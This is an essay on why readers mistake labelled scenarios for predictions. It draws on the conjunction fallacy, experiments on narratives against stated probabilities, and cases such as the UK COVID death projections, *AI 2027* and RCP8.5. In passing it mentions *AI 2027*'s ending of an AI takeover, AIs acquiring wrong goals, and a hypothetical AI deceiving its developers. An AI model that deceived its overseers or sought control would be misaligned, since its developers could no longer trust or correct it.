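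Historians dispute the panic, which weakens the comparison. Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argued in Slate in 2013 that newspapers had greatly exaggerated it, partly because radio was taking their advertising. In a telephone survey of about 5,000 households that night, only about 2% were listening to Welles. Other historians accept that some listeners were badly frightened but find little evidence of crowds fleeing their homes. Newspapers may have made listeners look more credulous than they were, and some reports about Wall Street in February 2026 could have done the same to their subjects.

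The psychologist Hadley Cantril studied the audience soon after the 1938 broadcast. He found that people who tuned in late, and so missed the introduction, were much more likely to take the play for news. Someone who sees only a headline or a screenshot of Citrini's unemployment figure is in the same position. Cantril's comparison is some evidence that the introduction worked as a disclaimer, but it isn't proof, because late listeners may have differed from the rest in other ways.

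### 4,000 deaths a day

At a televised briefing on 31 October 2020, Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced a second COVID-19 lockdown for England. Patrick Vallance, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, showed a chart of scenarios for daily deaths over the winter, produced by several groups of modellers. The highest, from Public Health England and Cambridge University, peaked at about 4,000 deaths a day, compared with about 1,000 on the worst days of the spring.

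The slide presented the curves as scenarios and stated their main assumption, that neither policy nor behaviour would change. They were projections, and the government was about to make their assumption false. Some journalists fairly reported that deaths "could" reach 4,000 a day without new measures. But politicians soon treated the figure as a prediction. On 4 November the former prime minister Theresa May told the House of Commons that the prediction of 4,000 deaths a day was already wrong before the government used it.

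May used the wrong word but had a good point, because calling a curve a scenario doesn't excuse showing one that has already proved wrong. The highest curve was several weeks old and implied about 1,000 deaths a day by the end of October, when the true figure was under 300. The government had introduced regional restrictions in mid-October, but COVID-19 deaths usually come weeks after infection, so the restrictions could hardly explain such a large gap so soon.

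Vallance told a parliamentary committee on 3 November that he had presented the chart as a scenario, and regretted it if this had not come across. Two days later the Office for Statistics Regulation, the official watchdog, criticised the government's use of COVID-19 data. It mainly objected that the government had not consistently published the data and assumptions behind its public figures in good time, which could confuse people and damage their trust in statistics. A clearer label would not have addressed that complaint. Critics needed the assumptions and the date of each curve to discover that the 4,000 figure was outdated.

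The occasion also made the label harder to believe. Viewers saw the chart minutes before the prime minister told them to stay at home, and would naturally assume the government was acting on what it expected to happen. Citrini's readers had a similar reason to doubt the label, since people usually read investment research to find out what to buy or sell.

### What a fair test would need

Many people discussed both scenarios as predictions even though they were labelled otherwise, so a label alone is not enough to prevent the mistake. But everyone who saw the British slide or read Citrini's full text was given the label, so nobody can tell how many more would have been misled without it. The label may have worked on most readers. Both cases also became famous because something went wrong, and labelled scenarios that readers understand correctly rarely get attention.

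A fair test would give randomly chosen readers the same story with no label, with Citrini's label, or with a label that includes a probability. Readers would then say how likely they think the author considers the events, and separately how likely they themselves consider them. A disclaimer could easily change the first answer and not the second. Researchers have run broadly similar experiments on financial stories. Ba's *Mispricing Narratives after Social Unrest* reports one in which laypeople and finance professionals predicted the share prices of companies that supply the police. Reading about the protests against police made both groups' predictions less accurate, while information about the companies' products made them more accurate. The experiment did not test disclaimers, but it gives some reason to think that relevant facts can help where a story misleads, and that professionals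 need them too.

Citrini had a probability estimate and could have written "we give this a 10–15% chance" in the preface and again beside the unemployment figure. A journalist would then have had something short and accurate to put in a headline. Investors might still have sold DoorDash, but they would have known how likely the author thought the scenario was.

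## Why does a detailed story seem more likely than it is?

If Citrini had printed van Geelen's 10–15% estimate in its preface, readers would still have read several thousand words of events, each following naturally from the one before. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people often judge such a sequence more likely than one of the events in it, even though a sequence can't be more likely than its least likely event.

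### What each step costs

Under the conjunction rule, the probability that two things both happen cannot exceed the probability of either one, so P(A and B) ≤ P(A). If A is "a company hands over its AI research in 2027" and B is "a whistleblower leaks a memo about it", then A happens whenever both happen, but A can also happen without a leak. The rule holds however closely the two events are connected.

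The probability of a whole story is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it. If a scenario has ten steps, each 90% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of completing the first two is 81%, the first five about 59%, and all ten 0.9^10, or about 35%. A reader who checks the steps one at a time will find each of them likely, even though the whole story probably won't happen.

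A story can't be more likely than its least likely detail. Lifland estimated a 10% or 20% chance that AIs would have the specific goals described in *AI 2027*, so the complete story is at most 20% likely, even if everything else in it is certain.

Multiplying the odds of each step can also make an outcome seem less likely than it is. In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. One surprise doesn't refute a 2% forecast, but the method was weak, because a candidate who has survived four stages is stronger than expected and should have better than even odds at the fifth. The 35% in the example also applies only to the full story. Its last event could happen in other ways, so it may be much more likely than 35%.

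### Why the longer version seems likelier

Tversky and Kahneman gave the standard explanation in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), after testing more than 3,000 people on dozens of problems. They argued that people usually judge how likely an event is by how well its description fits what they know, or by how strongly a cause would produce it, rather than by listing the ways it could happen and adding them up. An extra detail can improve the fit even though it lowers the probability.

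In a well-known problem, students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination. The great majority ranked "bank teller and active feminist" as more probable than "bank teller". When the researchers described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone correctly ranked "bank teller" as more probable.

A plausible cause can make a detailed story seem more likely, just as a personality description can. In another problem, 115 students considered a man picked at random from a health survey. When asked which was more probable, 58% wrongly chose "he has had a heart attack and is over 55" over "he has had a heart attack". Being over 55 makes a heart attack easier to believe. When the researchers asked about one man's heart attack and another, unrelated man's age, the error rate fell to 29%.

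Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when people estimate the chance that a cause and its effect will both happen, they find it more natural to ask how likely the effect is once the cause has happened, and that this higher number raises their estimate. Similarly, a reader of *AI 2027* who is asked how likely an AI takeover is may think partly of how likely it would be if the race with China, the leaked memo and the committee's vote had all happened.

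Everyday experience with witnesses may make this worse. Someone who describes a burglary in detail is more likely to have seen it than someone who is vague, so detail is often a fair sign of knowledge. But nobody has seen June 2028, so a detailed account of it isn't a sign of that kind of knowledge. In *The Foresight Paradox*, the futurist Cascio (2011) wrote that the more certain and detailed a forecast is, the more readily people accept it and the less likely it is to come true.

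Readers may also take "plausible" to mean "probable". *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, 2025) reports an experiment in which some people gave extreme but "still plausible" values for the forces in a scenario, while others gave extreme but "still probable" ones. The two sets of values were similar.

### The forecasters in Istanbul

Students might be bad at this, so Tversky and Kahneman also tested 115 people at an international forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work.

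One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations in the same year. Everyone chose from nine answers, which ran from "less than 0.01%" to "50% or more". The average was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. (These are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating.)

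The forecasters also gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption a 0.22% chance on its own and a 0.36% chance when it came with a dramatic rise in oil prices. In a separate test, 245 students put the chance of a North American flood that drowned more than 1,000 people at 2.2%, and the chance of a California earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1%.

In the Polish case, forecasters gave the longer version more than three times the probability of the shorter one. But both figures are below half a percent, so an error of this size would not by itself make anyone expect the event. The error also appears only between the two groups, because no forecaster saw both questions and so none contradicted themselves.

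### What if the story taught the reader something?

One objection is that the forecasters who read about Poland may have learned, or remembered, a way for relations to break down that the others had not considered. If so, they were right to give a higher number.

The objection works arithmetically. Suppose that a forecaster who isn't thinking about Poland gives a suspension a 0.14% chance. The forecaster then reads a question that mentions an invasion, and considers the invasion 1% likely, with a 47% chance of leading to a suspension. The forecaster now gives the invasion and suspension together a 0.47% chance, and a suspension by any route 0.61%. These estimates obey the conjunction rule throughout, and the original 0.14% was too low.

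Some of Tversky and Kahneman's own results fit this account. They found that adding a motive to a crime made the crime seem more likely when the motive was reasonable but did not come to mind at once. They also suspected that the oil effect was smaller because anyone who pictures a collapse in oil consumption will think of high prices anyway. In the Polish case, though, the question at most reminded professional forecasters of a cause they already knew about. Poland had been under martial law since December 1981, and people had feared a Soviet invasion for even longer.

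The objection cannot explain errors by people who see both statements side by side, as the students did in the heart attack problem. They could apply anything they learned from the longer statement to the shorter one. The objection also cannot explain the answers to a question about the tennis player Björn Borg, who had just won a fifth Wimbledon title. Of 93 people, 72% thought that if Borg reached the next final, he was more likely to lose the first set and win the match than to lose the first set.

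Perhaps these people read "lose the first set" as "lose the first set and the match". To check, the researchers gave 56 other students a series of possible results and asked which statements each result matched. Nearly all read the statements literally. In another test, 125 students bet on sequences of dice rolls for a $25 prize, with no mention of the word "probable". About 65% chose a sequence that was a shorter option with one extra roll added at the start, so it could win only if the shorter one did too.

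According to Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that many such errors disappear when questions are about frequencies instead of probabilities. The 1983 results partly support this. When students estimated percentages in a version of the heart attack problem, 65% broke the rule. When they estimated how many of 100 men fitted each description, 25% did. The error rate fell to 11% when they also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. The fallacy therefore depends heavily on how the question is asked, but stories about the future rarely prompt readers to count anything.

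A reader who raises the probability of an AI takeover after reading *AI 2027* may therefore be correcting an earlier failure of imagination, but it is a mistake to find the whole story likelier than one of its parts. Readers may also raise the probability too far, because a scenario usually shows them one route to an event and few of the ways it could fail to happen. In the ten-step example, each step has only a 10% chance of failing, yet there is a 65% chance that at least one fails. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who use scenarios to judge probabilities tend to give too much weight to the smooth sequence and too little to the many unlikely ways it could break down.

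### Picturing an event

People can also come to expect an event because they have pictured it. Shortly before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some students to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Afterwards, each group gave its imagined winner a better chance than the other group did, though neither had received new information about the candidates.

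Imagining something can change behaviour too. In an experiment reported in 1982, Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter told some homeowners in Arizona about the benefits of cable television and asked others to picture themselves enjoying them. About 20% of the first group later subscribed, compared with 47% of the second.

In a 2001 review, Gregory and Anne Duran concluded from such experiments that imagining a scenario can lead people to believe it will happen and to act accordingly. They advised forecasters who want a forecast accepted to use concrete examples, link the events causally and have readers picture themselves in the situation. People who write AI scenarios do much of this for other reasons, such as making their reasoning easy to criticise, but they may still make readers believe the scenario more, whether or not they want to.

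Trying to imagine an event can make it seem less likely if the event is hard to picture. In a 1985 study, Steven Sherman, Cialdini and two colleagues told students about an invented disease. Students who imagined having it with familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, thought they were more likely to catch it than students who had not imagined anything. Those who tried to imagine vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to catch it. Readers of an AI scenario can easily picture layoffs or a leaked memo, but they may find it much harder to picture an AI acquiring the wrong goals, and may underestimate the likelihood of that step for that reason alone.

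### A story next to a number

A forecaster might hope to prevent all this by giving a probability along with the story. *The Use of narrative evidence and explicit likelihood by decisionmakers* (Dieckmann, Slovic and Peters, 2009) reports two studies of how well people use a story and a probability together. The participants read invented intelligence reports about possible terrorist attacks in American cities. Dieckmann's 2007 doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Risk in Intelligence Forecasts*, gives fuller figures for what appear to be the same experiments.

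In one experiment, 305 people from the Eugene and Springfield area of Oregon each read a report that put the chance of an attack in Washington at about 5% or about 20%, in words or in numbers. Half read only a short summary, and the rest also read a narrative of the evidence. Everyone then rated the risk from 0 to 10.

| Stated chance | Summary only | Summary and narrative |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | 4.1 | 5.0 |
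| About 20% | 5.0 | 5.3 |

On average, readers rated a 5% threat with a narrative about as risky as a 20% threat without one. The effects of adding the narrative and of quadrupling the stated chance were both small compared with the differences between individual readers. The question was also about risk, which includes how bad an attack would be. A reader could reasonably be more worried after seeing the evidence, but the analyst had presumably already used it to arrive at the 5%. A reader who trusts the analyst and then raises the estimate because of the story is counting the evidence twice.

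Participants who read the narrative also found the report more useful and the analyst more knowledgeable and trustworthy. An author who left out the story to keep estimates accurate would therefore lead readers to think less of both the report and its author.

The other experiment measured judgments of likelihood directly. Its 87 participants all had degrees, and most were graduate or law students. Each read four reports of about a page, all with a narrative. One report contained no numbers, while the others gave a 1%, 5% or 10% chance of an attack, along with an estimate of the deaths and damage. The participants then estimated the chance themselves.

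| Report | Typical estimate | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative alone | 25% | 28% |
| Narrative and 1% | 5% | 22% |
| Narrative and 5% | 7% | 24% |
| Narrative and 10% | 15% | 26% |

The "typical" column uses an average that gives little weight to extreme answers. It shows that a stated probability brought most people's estimates down a long way. The ordinary average barely moved because a minority of participants went on giving very high estimates whatever the report said. Only 39% of participants consistently gave higher estimates as the stated chance rose, and about a third did not even rate the 10% attack as likelier than the 1% attack. (The answer scale was marked in steps of five points, which may explain why a 1% report produced a typical answer of 5%.)

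Even so, readers do worse without a number. In a pilot study, 17 psychology students read the narratives without numbers and gave the range of probabilities they considered reasonable. Some gave ranges of around 20% to 70%, and others put the chance at no more than 0.01%. In the main experiment, participants found reports with numbers more useful than those with only a narrative. A 10–15% estimate in Citrini's preface would probably have helped most readers, though some would have ignored it.

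Participants who found the evidence more credible and coherent also gave higher estimates, and this link was stronger than the effect of the stated chance. However, the link is weaker evidence of cause because Dieckmann did not vary the quality of the stories. Participants rated the evidence after giving their estimates, and those who already thought an attack likely may have been more easily convinced by it.

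### Who relies on the story?

Part of the difference between readers came from numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. Dieckmann and colleagues found that less numerate people relied more on the narrative and less on the stated probability than more numerate people did, and gave higher estimates overall.

In Dieckmann's experiment with graduates, the stated chance affected more numerate people's estimates much more. Estimates hardly changed with the stated chance among people a quarter of the way up the numeracy scores, but rose about seven times as steeply among those three-quarters of the way up. Even the lower scorers were not bad at arithmetic by ordinary standards. The group averaged 12.3 out of 15, compared with 9.7 in the Oregon community sample. Slides from Decision Research, the institute where the three researchers worked, say the published version of the study covered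 58 people, 91% of them graduate students. Evidently, even people with degrees can fail to use a probability when it comes with a story.

Being good with numbers may also protect a reader's probability estimates from the influence of stories more than it protects their sense of risk. Betsch, Haase and colleagues (2015), in *The narrative bias revisited*, told 277 German students that a vaccine for an invented disease caused adverse events in either 5% or 40% of people. The students then read 20 short personal reports, of which one or eight described an adverse event. When they estimated the probability of an adverse event as a percentage, the official figure had about five times as much influence as the reports. When they marked how risky the vaccination seemed on a line without numbers, the reports had more influence than the official figure. The reports had less influence on more numerate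 students' percentage estimates, but not on their ratings of risk.

The unnumbered rating also best predicted whether the students intended to get vaccinated. If AI scenarios work the same way, a reader could correctly repeat that the author gives a crisis a 10% chance and still support policies suited to a much higher chance. This mismatch would not show up in surveys that collect only percentages.

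### From one page to a whole scenario

These experiments used a sentence, a page or a set of short reports. *AI 2027* is far longer, which could make readers either more or less likely to believe it. It gives them more causes they may find convincing and more scenes to picture, but also more places to disagree. A reader who finds one absurd step is right to reject the full story, but may wrongly reject its ending too.

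The readers also differ. Dieckmann paid people to read about a danger they already understood, and asked for their views straight away. People choose to read AI scenarios, often know that the authors are arguing for something, and may form a view of AI policy months later from what they remember. Many of them are probably more numerate than the Oregon sample, and some forecast for a living, although the Istanbul results suggest that this protects them only partly. The reports in the experiments also concerned a single attack, whereas an AI scenario includes many events with very different probabilities, so readers would learn little about any one event from a probability for the whole story.

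Studies that use short texts may underestimate how useful scenarios are for forecasting. Goodwin and Wright (2025), in *Can Narrative‐Based Scenarios Support Quantitative Judgmental Forecasting?*, argued that scenarios can make forecasts more acceptable by giving people the reasons behind them. They found little evidence that scenarios reduce bias in people's forecasts, but suggested that this might be because researchers had tested abbreviated versions. Someone who reads all of *AI 2027* and its supplements might make a better estimate than someone who reads a one-page summary, because the full text explains which parts are guesses. Most people who have heard of the scenario have probably read something closer to the summary.

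## Do readers who get several scenarios avoid settling on one?

If one vivid scenario makes people too ready to expect it, an obvious remedy is to give them several conflicting ones. Scenario planners have relied on this idea for decades. A manager who has worked through scenarios for both an oil shortage and an oil glut should be less inclined to treat either as certain, and should look for a plan that works in both.

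By 1981, 38% of Fortune 1000 companies said they used scenarios. More than three decades later, *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) found only three experiments on whether scenarios change managers' judgment, all with students as participants.

"Settling on one" could also mean several things. A reader might give a wide range of dates for an event and still feel sure of the one in the middle, or keep the same forecast but choose a safer plan. Researchers have measured ranges, confidence, forecasts and decisions, and scenarios don't affect them all in the same way.

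### Wider ranges and more confidence

In 1993, the management scholar Paul Schoemaker reported the best-known result in favour of scenarios. MBA students chose strategic issues they cared about, such as a company's profit margin or market share. They gave a best estimate and a range they thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value. After working through scenarios, they gave both again, and their ranges were wider.

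Schoemaker suggested that scenarios help correct one bias with another. People tend to give ranges that are too narrow, but a detailed story makes an unusual outcome seem likelier than it is (the conjunction fallacy), which leads them to widen their ranges. However, every student in the comparison used scenarios, so some of the widening could have come from answering the same question twice.

In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (Kuhn and Sniezek, 1996), 186 psychology undergraduates read one, two or no scenarios about quantities such as the world's population or Chicago's murder rate, then forecast the quantity over the next fifty years. Reading any scenario made them more confident in their forecasts, and those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

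The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Kuhn and Sniezek separated confidence, the belief that one's forecast is right, from uncertainty about which values are possible. The number and type of scenarios did affect their participants' uncertainty. Someone who reads two stories about AI might widen their range for AGI from 2027–2030 to 2027–2045, yet feel surer of their best guess because they have read something on the subject. A survey question about confidence alone would miss the wider range.

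### People pick a favourite

People may also keep one scenario and ignore the rest. In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios While Predicting Task*, Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) asked students when they would finish a piece of coursework. In one experiment with 99 students, some wrote a best-case and a worst-case story about the work, with the order varied between students, and the rest wrote nothing. On average, those who wrote the stories expected to finish 2.9 days before the deadline in the best case and 0.4 days before it in the worst.

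All the students then predicted when they would really finish. Those who had written the best case first said 1.95 days before the deadline, those who had written the worst case first said 1.17, and those who had written nothing said 2.01. These differences were not statistically significant. Among the students who wrote scenarios, predictions closely followed their own best case and had no detectable link with their worst case. Yet the students finished only 0.7 days early. Each group had about 33 people and their answers varied widely, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from writing the worst case first.

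In another experiment, 107 students wrote three stories about the same coursework. For each new story, they had to imagine that the earlier ones had not come true. Only the date in the first story helped to predict their final answer. They rated the first story's plausibility at 8.0 out of 10, the second's at 4.9 and the third's at 3.0.

Wishful thinking seems to be part of the reason, since people did take pessimistic stories into account when they predicted when someone else would finish. Readers of an AI scenario are not predicting when they will finish their own work, so this bias may be weaker among them.

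But wishful thinking can't explain a later result in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental to judgmental demand* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019). Sixty-eight business students forecast next week's demand for six phones and tablets, using graphs of the past twenty weeks. The figures were artificial and varied randomly around 125 units, so 125 was the best forecast for every product. One group saw only the graphs. The other two also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product, in either mild or strong language. For one phone, the best case described good reviews and a promotion, and the worst case described a dispute with a supplier.

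The students without scenarios were wrong by 16.9 units on average. Those with scenarios were wrong by about 40% more, 24.3 units if the language was mild and 23.4 if it was strong. A commercial forecasting program was wrong by 10.7. The students also had to divide a factory's capacity of 750 units between the six products. A plan that maximized sales would have sold 696 units on average. The plans of the group without scenarios would have led to sales of 665, and those of the other groups 628 and 643. When the researchers recalculated the plans with the program's forecasts in place of the students' own, the groups no longer differed significantly, so the scenarios had made the plans worse by making the forecasts less accurate.

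Students without scenarios mostly expected the next week to resemble the latest one. For the steadier products, if the latest figure was 10 units above average, their forecasts tended to be about 11 units too high. Forecasts from students given scenarios tended to be about 15 units too high. Goodwin and colleagues concluded that these students had used whichever scenario matched the latest movement and discounted the other.

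The researchers inferred this from the pattern of errors. Both scenarios in a pair gave reasons for demand to change, so students may have mistaken the latest random movement for the start of a change. The test also put scenarios at a disadvantage, because demand was random and nothing in the stories could help anyone predict it, whereas in a real company a dispute with a supplier would be relevant to the forecast.

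The scenarios didn't make students more cautious either. Each student estimated the chance that demand would fall within 5% of their forecast, and the researchers used this to calculate how much variation the student expected. The expected variation was too low in 402 of 408 cases, and the groups did not differ significantly. Schnaars and Topol found something similar in 1987. People who received an optimistic, a pessimistic and a middle scenario became more confident in their sales forecasts but no more accurate. Even so, the business students rated the scenarios' usefulness for forecasting at about 4.3 out of 5. People's reports that scenarios helped them are therefore poor evidence that the scenarios did help.

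### An opposite story changes the first one

The same three researchers and two colleagues (Goodwin, Gönül et al., 2019) also asked people to forecast on the assumption that one particular scenario would come true. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting when assessing the implications of worst and* reports two experiments, on product demand and a stock market index, in which forecasts for a best case depended on whether the forecaster had also read a worst case. Reading the worst case shouldn't change a forecast that assumes the best case will happen.

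*Judgmental adjustments and scenario use* (Önkal, Gönül and Goodwin, 2020) later summarised the effect. When people had both the best-case and worst-case scenarios rather than just one, their forecasts were higher for the best case and lower for the worst. They were also more confident in these forecasts.

Someone who reads about a mild AI slump next to an AI boom may remember the slump as worse than its author described it. This exaggeration could help an analyst who builds a range from the two cases, because the range would be wider and people's ranges are usually too narrow. But it is a problem for anyone who wants to know what a single scenario implies.

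### A day with transport experts

Experts with a real decision to make might behave differently from students. Phadnis and colleagues ran day-long workshops at a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal transport agency in the United States. The participants included company owners, transport executives and government planners, chosen for their knowledge of the region. They knew their host would use their advice in its long-range planning.

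The researchers assigned each expert at random to one of three or four scenarios. The experts read their scenario beforehand and spent the morning discussing it in a group. They then used poker chips to vote on how useful possible investments, such as highways and rail lines, would be in that future. In the afternoon everyone saw all the scenarios and compared the results. At the port and the state department, the experts also said privately whether the host should make each investment over the next thirty years, and how sure they were.

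At the port, the experts' average confidence was 81.1% before the workshop and 81.4% after it. At the state department, the experts were "highly certain" of 46% of their judgments both before and after. These overall figures barely changed because increases and decreases in confidence cancelled out. The experts changed their advice, their confidence or both in 55% of judgments at the state department and 69% at the port.

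By lunchtime each expert had used only one scenario, assigned at random, and that was enough to shift their advice towards investments that suited it. At the port, when experts changed their judgment of an investment that had done well in their scenario, they became more favourable 63% of the time, compared with 47% for all changed judgments. When the investment had looked wasteful, they became less favourable 69% of the time, compared with 53% overall. Experts changed 37% of the judgments they had been certain of, compared with 71% of all judgments.

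The third workshop, at the federal agency, came closer to testing what scenario planners promise. The 27 experts there recommended how to invest in 13 kinds of infrastructure. Their four options ranged from building specific projects to allocating money without choosing the projects yet. After using several scenarios, they recommended specific projects 50% of the time, down from 65%, and the two most flexible options 34% of the time, up from 20%.

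This is encouraging, but Phadnis and colleagues could not run a control group, because the agencies wanted every expert's advice. A day of listening to colleagues could have had some of the same effect without any scenarios. The questionnaire also indicated which options were more flexible. The statistical tests treated the 351 pairs of answers as independent, although they came from only 27 people. This makes the result look more certain than it is.

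### Scenarios against forecasts

*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) compared scenarios with their main alternative, best-estimate probabilities. Participants used a decision tool to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, given several goals and a very uncertain future. The tool presented either best-estimate probabilities or a set of alternative scenarios, according to the Center for Climate Systems Research's project description, also titled *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*.

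Both groups explored the strategies in much the same way, but people with scenarios chose robust strategies, which do well across the whole range of futures, significantly more often than people with forecasts. Gong and colleagues thought this was largely because the scenario group paid more attention to the worst cases. Newby-Clark's students had ignored their worst cases, but they were making predictions about themselves, while Gong's participants were choosing a policy for a fishery.

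A robust strategy is sometimes the worse choice. Suppose a high catch limit earns 100 if fish stocks stay healthy and nothing if they collapse, while a low limit earns 60 either way. If the chance of a collapse is 30%, the high limit earns 70 on average, so choosing the low limit gives up 10 on average for safety. That is sensible if a collapse would ruin the town, but wasteful if the fleet could easily move elsewhere. Above a 40% chance of collapse, the low limit also earns more on average. A reader who gets the two scenarios without probabilities can't tell whether the chance of collapse is above or below 40%.

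### Asking for a surprise

Authors who want readers to consider a wider range of outcomes could also change the question. In the experiment in which people treated "plausible" much like "probable", Derbyshire asked another group for "surprising" values. The 264 participants, all with degrees, looked at diagrams of what might drive COVID-19 deaths in England and British house prices up or down, along with a recent figure for each (a median of £264,244 for house prices). They then gave a high and a low value for the following year.

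The gap between the two house-price values averaged about £193,000 for people asked for surprising values, £91,000 for plausible values and £76,000 for probable ones. The effect on COVID-19 deaths was in the same direction but less than half as large, relative to the spread of the answers. Diagrams with more causes and connections made no detectable difference.

Everyone had seen one diagram that led to a high value and another that led to a low one, so the wider range came from a single word in the question. This is partly to be expected, because people who are asked for surprising numbers will give more extreme ones. They may not think those numbers are any more likely than the other groups did. But a planner can't prepare for a house price that nobody has mentioned, so the wording may be useful even if it doesn't change anyone's probabilities.

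### Why the experiments disagree

Newby-Clark and colleagues noticed that confidence had risen in studies that gave people ready-made scenarios and fallen in studies that asked people to write their own. This may be because people find their own stories more plausible and relevant. The pattern fits the results of Schoemaker and of Kuhn and Sniezek, but it rests on only five studies. It fits the transport workshops poorly, since the experts there received ready-made scenarios and their average confidence did not change.

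Prior knowledge may matter as much. Schoemaker's students chose issues they knew, whereas few psychology undergraduates have thought much about Chicago's murder rate fifty years from now. A page on an unfamiliar subject gives readers new reasons, which may make them more confident. Readers who know the subject well may instead discover something they had left out. The transport experts knew the most, and they also spent an afternoon comparing results with colleagues who had used other scenarios, which hardly any reader of a published scenario does.

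The task readers are given probably matters most. Scenarios worked best when people chose a plan, as in the fishery and the federal agency, and worst when they had to give a single number or date. This makes sense, because a plan can allow for two futures, whereas someone who reads five scenarios and is asked "so when will it happen?" has to settle on one of them or on something in between. People often ask this question when they talk about AI scenarios.

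### Two endings and one timeline

*AI 2027* gives readers two endings to the race but only one timeline leading up to them. If contrasting scenarios work as planners hope, the two endings should make readers less sure that AIs will take over, or that humans will stay in control. But they give readers no reason to be less sure that a superhuman coder will arrive in March 2027, because that happens before the story splits. Readers might even be more confident in the early events because both versions include them, though none of these experiments tested stories with a shared beginning.

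Together, the two endings can't be more likely than the shared timeline they branch from. Suppose an author gives that timeline a 20% chance and thinks that, if it happens, the race ending has a 60% chance and the slowdown ending 40%. The race ending then has a 12% chance overall and the slowdown ending 8%, which leaves 80% for futures the text doesn't describe. A reader who assumes one of the two endings must happen would give them 60% and 40% instead.

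The experiments on opposite scenarios suggest that the race and slowdown endings of *AI 2027* could each make the other look worse than it would alone. And if readers favour whichever story fits the latest evidence, as the business students seem to have done, news of an AI deceiving its developers might push them towards the race ending and news of a treaty towards the slowdown. Applying these results to *AI 2027* takes some guesswork, because the students had short paragraphs about phones and a graph of random numbers, while readers of *AI 2027* have a long argument and plenty of real news, some of which ought to change their minds.

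Lifland worried that a single ending would make the team look too confident. His worry was about what readers think the authors believe, while the experiments measured people's own forecasts and choices. The second ending may well have kept the team from looking too confident to people who read both endings, but it didn't help people who relied on Inc. magazine, which reported human extinction as the authors' prediction.

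To make readers less attached to one date, a set of scenarios would have to vary the date. Shell's planners did this by writing versions in which their oil disruption came 5 and 15 years late. Someone writing about AI could likewise have the superhuman coder arrive in 2027 in one version, 2032 in another and 2045 in a third. Readers might still stick with the version they read first, as the students did with their coursework.

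## How did a high-emissions climate scenario become "business as usual"?

Many readers of climate scenarios settled on one future, even though researchers usually publish scenarios in sets, which should make this less likely than with a single story. RCP8.5, a scenario with very high greenhouse gas concentrations, appeared in 2011 as the highest of four. Within a few years researchers and journalists were widely calling it "business as usual", as if it showed what would happen unless governments acted on climate change. In April 2026 the scientists who design such scenarios replaced its successor with a much lower one, and in May President Trump declared that the old projections had been wrong.

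### Forty scenarios and no odds

In 2000 the IPCC published forty emissions scenarios based on four storylines, which are narratives about population, wealth, technology and trade over the 21st century. Science of Doom (2019), a climate blog, quotes the one called A2, in which regions remain very different from one another, birth rates converge slowly and the world's population keeps growing. None of the forty scenarios included new climate policies, and the IPCC declined to say how likely any of them was.

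In 2001 the IPCC combined these scenarios with climate models and projected between 1.4°C and 5.8°C of warming from 1990 to 2100. The climatologist Stephen Schneider complained in Nature that policymakers needed to know whether the top of such a range was a serious danger or a remote one. He argued that if experts refused to estimate the odds, less knowledgeable people would. Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper soon calculated a 90% range of 1.7°C to 4.9°C, but they had to assume that the scenarios were equally likely.

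Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the IPCC scenarios, argued against assigning probabilities to them. Scientists can narrow down a physical quantity by measuring it repeatedly, but future emissions depend on people's decisions, which the scenarios themselves may influence. They feared the probabilities would be guesswork that looked scientific. New technology makes the odds especially hard to estimate. Science of Doom gives the example of Lord Kelvin, who concluded in 1895 that heavier-than-air flying machines were impossible. An expert of that time would have considered emissions from air travel very unlikely.

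This is a good argument against precise probabilities, but a less convincing reason to say nothing about likelihood. An expert who can't choose between 5% and 15% may still be sure that a scenario is less likely than not.

Granger Morgan and David Keith argued in 2008 that the storylines themselves were misleading. Drawing on Tversky and Kahneman's work, they argued that each added detail makes a storyline seem more probable and makes it harder to think of other ways to reach the same emissions. A few detailed storylines would therefore leave people considering too narrow a range of futures, although the storylines were meant to widen that range. Their evidence came from psychology experiments on other topics, not from tests of people using climate scenarios. Later experiments with sets of scenarios have given mixed results.

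### Four pathways in a hurry

By 2007 the forty scenarios were out of date, and climate modellers needed new ones by 2010 for the next IPCC report. *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario* (Hausfather, 2019) describes how researchers met the deadline. Normally, energy modellers would calculate emissions from storylines, and climate modellers would then calculate the warming. This time, researchers chose four "representative concentration pathways" (RCPs) for greenhouse gases and gave them straight to the climate modellers, while others began work on socioeconomic scenarios to match.

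The number in each name is the pathway's radiative forcing in 2100, a measure of how much extra heat greenhouse gases and other influences trap. RCP2.6 reaches 2.6 watts per square metre, and the others reach 4.5, 6.0 and 8.5. The matching socioeconomic scenarios were supposed to be ready for the IPCC's 2013 report but did not appear until 2017, so researchers spent several years using pathways meant as a stopgap.

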